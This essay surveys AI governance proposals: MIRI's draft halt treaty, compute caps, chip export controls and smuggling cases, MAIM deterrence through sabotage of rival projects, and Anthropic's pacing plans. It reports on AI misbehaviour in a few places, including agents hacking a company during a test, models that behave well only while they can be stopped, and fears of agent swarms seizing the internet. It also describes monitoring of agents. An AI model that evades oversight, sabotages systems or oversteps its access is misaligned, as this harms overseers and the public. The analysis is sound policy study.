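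That fear may have little time to take effect, since the draft leaves the chips in place. On the authors' assumptions about chip speed, a government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Passing 10²⁴ would not be a disaster in itself, since dozens of models have already done so. But the draft gives a government accused of cheating five days to explain itself, and although that is quick for diplomacy, it is slow if the dangerous level of compute turns out to be close to today's.

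Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a member that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against requiring this to keep the benefits of existing AI, and say they are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

### Why research has to stop as well

Any fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. On the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might not need large clusters.

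So the draft also restricts research on more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread training across many small sites. It does not restrict work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. The paper calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defends this one as the only way to make the compute limits last.

Enforcement might be easier than it sounds because few people do this work. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They also point to the American doctrine that information on nuclear weapons is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out. But when the American government invoked the doctrine in 1979 to try to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb, it dropped the case before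 the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

Tracking researchers and centralising computers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This argument should be most persuasive to people who think someone will be able to control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that nobody will, and in that case dictatorship is a smaller danger than the superintelligence itself.

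A better reply is that the draft would require only limited monitoring. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would watch everyone all the time, whereas MIRI's inspectors would watch large clusters of chips and a fairly small profession. Such limited monitoring would be enough only while dangerous training needs a lot of hardware. If ordinary home computers could do it, governments would have to monitor those too or abandon the halt, and MIRI's authors say such monitoring would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. The research ban limits the freedom of a few thousand people partly to avoid surveillance of everyone else.

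### Stopping before AI can do the research

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, for two reasons. Watching a few thousand researchers achieves little if AI systems can do their work, and running a model is much harder to police than training one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model can run on only a few chips, even if training it took thousands. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they would struggle to find every rack that could run a stolen copy of the model trained there.

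A government also could not undo its mistake by deleting the model. The weights of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that erased every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett, who also co-wrote the 2025 draft, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The drafters thought there was still time. They believed the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. That judgement quickly became outdated. On PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI agents can improve an open-weight model, the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research.

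Improving one model's training is only part of what researchers at a frontier company do, but it is a clear example of the research the 2025 draft would restrict. Experiments on small models may also use too little compute for the draft's training limits to apply. A halt that began now would probably have to control what people do with existing models as well as how they train new ones. The draft left out controls on the use of existing models because they are more intrusive and might not work.

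In August 2026, Barnett's paper still treated existing systems as safe enough to leave running. But it also classed a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a harmful model, or if somebody could modify it to do so. Some current models are at least close to meeting that definition, so the margin of safety has become narrow. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and that governments may recognise it only after passing it.

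### A higher cap and a way out

A halt need not be as strict as MIRI's. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would ban any AI system that uses more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, which is a thousand times MIRI's limit and more than anyone had used when he published the proposal (*Keep the Future Human*, 2025, Chapter 8). He would build enforcement into the chips, which would stop working unless their owners kept renewing a licence.

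Below the cap, Aguirre relies mainly on licences and the courts. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Developers whose systems lacked one of these properties, or who could show that their systems were safe, would face lighter rules. Aguirre hopes that companies would then build specialised tools instead.

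This plan would be much less disruptive but correspondingly less safe if today's methods are already close to producing something dangerous. If research continued and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, developers under MIRI's limit would take about six years to reach the capability that Aguirre's limit would permit immediately. Aguirre accepts that better methods might require a lower cap or make the cap useless, but the essay's main measures do not include a ban on research.

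Aguirre proposes a limit on how fast a system may run, which MIRI's draft lacks. The limit, 10²⁰ operations per second, would let a single system use about 100,000 H100s. That might restrain one enormous superintelligence, but it would hardly slow automated research, because the same hardware could run thousands of copies of a model that needs only a few chips.

Both plans also leave uncertain when the restrictions should end. MIRI's agreement has no expiry date and might last for decades. Its authors suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) and governments can control misuse. They admit a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

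Finke looked at past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set criteria for its own end. A condition for ending an AI halt would be hard to write, because companies with money at stake would try to satisfy its wording without making AI safe. A simple expiry date would let them prepare to race as soon as it passed. Finke recommends a halt for a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start of the halt would decide the conditions for relaxing it.

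Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. MIRI's rule is better suited to a danger that a single defector could cause, but a government that fears being trapped may prefer Finke's, or refuse to sign at all.

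### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for their proposed agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept that statement when they republished the proposal in conference proceedings that July.

Some critics think the will to halt can never exist, because each state would gain by cheating even if all would be better off stopping together. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, illustrated the point with the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to pursue superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper on the game theory of a moratorium, reports this example but disputes the critics' conclusion, and identifies conditions under which stopping would be in a state's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh found much the same for companies that face a high enough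 risk. In both cases leaders have to believe in the danger, and Alibaba's investment suggests that the leaders of at least one important company do not yet.

Believing in the danger would not be enough to justify a worldwide halt either. MIRI's proposal draws on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that in the book they argue far more fully that the danger is real than that a treaty is the best remedy or that one is needed now.

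MIRI's researchers have tried to close this gap elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It rejects all but one, in which governments build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long halt.

In the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues also reject two popular alternatives. One is to build defences, which they think would fail against at least some technologies that make attack much cheaper or easier than defence, possibly including biological weapons. The other is a short pause during which AI systems solve the alignment problem. They accept that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble because the systems might themselves be misaligned or not capable enough.

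The halt is also a gamble, as the authors partly recognise. They expect that leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the agreement and racing to build superintelligence first. Their argument requires only that a halt be more likely to succeed than the alternatives. That is plausible if alignment is as hard as they believe, but much less so if careful developers can solve it in a few years.

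Political positions have begun to shift. MIRI notes that in 2026 AI companies' chief executives and more than a thousand of their employees called for a possible slowdown, and that Chinese statements since 2017 have expressed willingness to work with other countries on AI governance. A slowdown is a much smaller commitment than a halt, and willingness to cooperate on governance is a smaller commitment than either.

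MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft sets out a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking their own chips. They would then open direct lines between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would agree on binding limits and bring in other countries only after testing ways to check compliance.

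Barnett's recommendations for 2026 are similarly modest. They include keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures would make a halt possible if governments later wanted one, but would not themselves stop AI development.

A gradual approach could lead governments to act too late. MIRI expects that a crisis or near miss might suddenly create the political will for a halt, as has happened with other policies. Barnett classifies a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, but more efficient training methods and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A model that nobody can reliably delete could therefore cause the event that finally persuades governments to stop.

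## The case for keeping dangerous AI in few hands

A less ambitious alternative to a worldwide halt would let a few powerful states and their companies continue developing AI while keeping the most dangerous systems from everyone else. The best-known plan of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

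Some proponents of keeping dangerous AI in few hands would treat rogue actors and great powers differently. A terrorist group may not care about retaliation, so they would deny it the means to build or use dangerous AI, an approach called nonproliferation. Nobody can deny a great power those means for long, but it has a lot to lose, so they would deter it with threats.

### Keeping AI from rogue actors

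Nonproliferation starts with knowing where advanced AI chips are. Governments would license sales, track resales and inspect data centres. They could also check a chip's location by having it reply to a signal from a server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the signal, the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away.

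Developers would also have to guard their models' weights, because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. And they would need safeguards against attackers who use the models as ordinary customers. They could train the models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of anyone who wants help with sensitive biology.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. Both are physical, scarce and very hard to make, so governments can count them and watch the few places that produce them. The comparison doesn't extend to a model's weights, which anyone can copy. It is also imperfect for chips. Thousands of ordinary businesses use them, and better training methods are reducing the number a developer needs faster than the amount of plutonium in a bomb has ever shrunk. Helen Toner, an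 AI policy researcher, objects that nonproliferation would therefore need ever more intrusive controls.

Chip controls are better at stopping rogue actors from training a model than from running one. A criminal group with the $1 million budget RAND assumes could buy about 32 H100s at 2025 prices. It would need a year to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but it could run a stolen or downloaded frontier model immediately. Keeping dangerous AI from such a group therefore depends mainly on guarding model weights, which no longer works if any capable developer publishes its own.

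### How chip controls have fared

The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022. This is a harder test than keeping chips from terrorists, because Chinese companies have billions of dollars to spend and many legitimate suppliers.

American policy has also been inconsistent. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

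Chinese companies could use restricted chips in other countries. The Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's global licensing rule, but it didn't replace the rule until November 2026. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). These chips could pass every location check because the companies rented them over the internet.

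The department had tried to clarify part of the law in May 2026 with guidance confirming that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is based (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). Officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close, and lawyers told Liu that the document was more a clarification than a new restriction (*What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026).

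The November rule goes further. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, too recently for anyone to know how well it works.

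Smugglers have also moved chips into China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion worth of servers (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). Another indictment in December alleged that the group had shown American inspectors replica servers after sending the real ones to China, and that some customers had ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). In October the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company accused of smuggling another $300 million of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Smugglers usually use companies that look legitimate, relabel the goods and route them through Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia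 Equipment to China* (2026).

At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, which could do 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about two weeks if assembled in one place. The official in charge of American export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. If the charges are true, a single smuggling operation supplied the equivalent of two fifths of the official's estimate for 2025, probably in better chips.

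Prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who were caught, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of chips gets through. The controls have probably cost Chinese companies money and slowed them down. But the best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, partly because of distillation, so the controls have not kept frontier AI in American hands. Replica servers can fool a visiting inspector, which strengthens the case for chips that report their own location. Still, a terrorist group would find it much harder than a large Chinese company to obtain tens of thousands of chips and a building to put them in.

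### An interest that rivals share

China and the United States both have reason to fear terrorists and criminals with powerful AI. In a set of essays from Brookings, *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue consider whether the two countries could work together against this threat.

Kyle Chan proposes that the US and China adopt common rules on what models may help with in hacking, chemistry and biology, so that an attacker refused by an American model can't get the same help from a Chinese one. He also wants the two governments to share information on people who try to misuse AI, and to set up a crisis hotline they could use if, for example, a criminal group disguised a cyberattack on one country as the work of the other.

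Zheng Lefeng thinks cooperation here is easier than on most security questions because neither country would have to limit its own AI development. But he doubts the methods of nuclear nonproliferation will work for AI. They relied on strict control of materials, on governments policing their own companies and citizens, and on agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. The major powers could reach a similar agreement on AI, but materials would be much harder to control because so many civilians already have models and computing power. Michael O'Hanlon adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control practical. He doubts the two countries could stop determined groups while preparing to use the same technologies against each other, and suggests they need a settlement over Taiwan.

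Chan's common rules would do little about open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. An agreement not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models would do more, but it would disadvantage companies in both countries, and the Chinese authors show little interest in it. Qi Haotian opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities because they could hold back poorer countries, and Zheng rejects comprehensive denial of technology. Both would concentrate on the most catastrophic uses. So although the two sides agree about whom to stop, they agree much less about which technology to withhold.

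The US and China have taken up the easiest proposal. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Zheng regards cooperation between the two countries as only a first step towards a system that includes others, because attackers will look for the least regulated country. That next step looks unlikely for now, because Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported in November that the two presidents held opposing positions.

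### Deterring great powers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to build a superintelligence before it succeeds, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to strike back deters a nuclear attack. MAIM relies instead on striking first. They think states will drift into this standoff anyway and should try to make it stable.

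A state would begin with covert interference, such as corrupting a rival's training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to attacking targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The threat can only work if a state can see its rival's project, know when to act, and stop the project without starting a war.

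The project may be hard to detect. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could also mistake a large cloud-computing project for an attempt to build superintelligence and attack it.

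Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. The reply is fair, but mistakes do more harm under a strategy that calls for attacking first. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, also argues that the hope for inspections is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, but the threat is supposed to come first.

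The need for visibility also conflicts with keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what the companies are doing. But spies who can watch a project may also be able to copy its weights, and rogue actors might steal any of those copies.

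*Superintelligence Strategy* gives as its main example of when to act an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely without humans. Abecassis objects that progress towards this point is gradual, so a developer can keep advancing without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. AI agents' scores on PostTrainBench, for example, have risen without any particular score being an obvious place to draw a line. He adds that once a recursion began, it might be too fast to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, and argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with one.

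It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it. Abecassis notes that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and that the Stuxnet worm, a cyberweapon used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that the supply of chips is fragile.

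Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic objection: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *V* be the value of winning, *q* the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *C* any further cost of being attacked. If stopping is worth zero, racing is worth

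(1 − *q*)*V* − *qC*

A state will therefore race unless the further penalty, *C*, is greater than *V*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The penalty must exceed a ninth of the value of winning if sabotage works 90% of the time, and the whole value if it works half the time. If winning means world domination, deterring a state probably requires threatening much more than a data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage must spend money protecting itself, which slows it down, and other states can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. This is plausible, but it means MAIM would delay superintelligence more than prevent it.

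The threat of wider attacks also increases the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous, and that gradual escalation leaves time to negotiate. Some of their critics would rather make states less afraid of coming second. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. That approach would work best if the country that is behind could survive and catch up. Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead while they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a few months into an overwhelming advantage.

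Delaney puts rough numbers on the dispute, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The result is fragile, since raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39% and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

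Whether that delay would be worth the risk of war depends largely on how hard alignment is. Delaney notes that if researchers have almost no chance of solving it without a long pause, forcing one could be justified despite some risk of escalation. If careful developers can solve it with a more modest slowdown, governments have much less reason to threaten each other's data centres.

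## The case for careful developers and a slower pace

A company close to building very powerful AI faces what writers on AI strategy call the deployment problem: moving fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving slowly may let a less careful developer get there first. The usual analogy is a race through a minefield in which one runner's misstep could kill everyone, including the most careful runner.

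Besides choosing how fast to move, a careful leading developer can work on alignment by building systems with limited aims, having AI systems check one another, or looking inside a model for signs of deception. It can test for danger and show rivals what it finds. It can also make agreements with competitors or merge with one. It can share safety techniques while keeping its model weights secure, and help governments find and stop reckless projects. Once it has good reason to trust a system, it can release that system quickly so that people can use it to defend themselves against more dangerous ones.

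Commercial incentives reward only some safety work. A model that is safe enough to sell may still be dangerous if it behaves well only when people can stop it. Even if safety added 10% to the work, some competitors might skip it. A company is also likely to be too lenient when it judges whether its own system is ready.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on similar reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In terms of the pessimists' formula, he thinks developers largely choose *p*, the yearly risk from each actor. Their safeguards affect whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon, and their training methods affect whether people lose control of it. He believes the risks can be "very small" if developers make the right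 choices.

One company's choices cannot achieve that for a whole industry, so Amodei relies on imitation, which he calls a "race to the top". Competitors can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they have a reason to match practices that attract staff and customers. When recruits say they joined because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

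This is plausible for practices that are cheap and easy for recruits to see, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to spread restraint, because a company that holds back a model loses revenue to those that don't. Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic would be judging its own work, with a lot of money at stake.

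### Why the leaders now want to slow down

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind after AI began to accelerate its own development and OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

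In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, many of them Amodei's competitors, had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

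Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause now (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not promise to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to a game in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each player fears being the only one to cooperate.

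In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals hold back only if they recognise that the danger is great. The letter is good evidence that senior people at competing companies recognise this. It is weaker evidence that they would accept burdensome limits, since signing did not commit their employers to anything.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

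Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Both models may make the same mistakes, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But if Anthropic used the same method throughout, rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

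According to the same report, Anthropic's automated monitors blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August, or about one in every 47,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review roughly the 50 most serious. So human oversight already depends heavily on AI systems to choose what people review.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times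 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

AI is still much worse at research that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People may therefore stay involved in choosing what to research, even if AI does most of the coding and experiments.

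These findings strengthen the case for slowing down. If the pace of progress doubles, safety researchers have six months to prepare for changes that would once have taken a year, and their own work may not speed up as much. A company can also use a new model for research before releasing it, so a rule that applies only at release may take effect too late.

### Three steps and a speed limit

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would embed outside evaluators with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. The companies would need government support, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while the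 United States kept its export controls on China.

Embedded evaluators come first because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to go slowly unless someone can check it. They would inspect training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that the company can require them to redact sensitive details but cannot veto their conclusions.

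In November Amodei outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after training, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

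These measures would probably gain much less time than Amodei wants. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effects using models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland assumed the waits would apply to every improvement in an AI model, however small.

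| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
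| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate | Lifland |

The gains are small because research continues during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. But if a 60-day wait gains about two days of delay for each day of waiting, and longer waits gain at the same rate, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months after each model.

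A speed limit also needs a definition that developers cannot easily get around, for example by making a series of small improvements, none of them significant by itself. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so that small gains add up. The wait would begin when the developer gave an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's exact weights, so the start date would be easy to check. But the auditor would need access to the company's internal systems to find out which model its researchers were actually using.

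Pachocki has proposed limits based on what models can do instead of on time. Companies would measure pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. He notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its models much better at AI research.

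### The dispute over Anthropic

Critics of Anthropic argue that the company is making the race worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading the race to the top also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. That is a bad trade if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes they are. A company could also set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent.

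Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. This may be true, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic makes the industry safer, because nobody can observe the industry without it. In the race models, a strong new competitor can increase the danger even if its founders would prefer to be careful, which is some reason for concern.

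Other critics focus on self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In the September essay, Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself, because it supports regulation.

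Some of the proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking easy rules. Amodei wants to let states pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed AI legislation. A rule could also favour Anthropic and still make everyone safer.

Anthropic's record on voluntary promises is a better reason for doubt. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which showed that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome. This is a strong argument for binding rules, though Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals continue. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone.

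Karpf has a similar worry about embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects evaluators to become like Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor before the energy company collapsed. They might also hope for a much better-paid job at the company they assess. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It can also disclose when redactions affect its findings. Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. Until it does, evaluators can warn the public but cannot stop a training run.

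Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the company should stop immediately and explain why. He calculates that if people lost control after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each would gain only 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to stop, with or without guarantees from competitors.

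Stopping might delay a catastrophe by only a few months, and make it more likely, if a less careful company took the lead. But if stopping convinced governments that the danger was real, it could achieve far more than another safety technique. Lifland hopes for something like this. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

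### Developers a few months behind

Even excellent precautions at the leading companies would not stop others from building dangerous AI. In the earlier example, ten actors each carry a 1% yearly risk, for a combined risk of 63% over ten years. If the three leaders cut their risk by nine tenths and the other seven change nothing, the total falls only to 52%. If all ten cut their risk by nine tenths, it falls to just under 10%, so most of the benefit comes from other developers copying the leaders' precautions.

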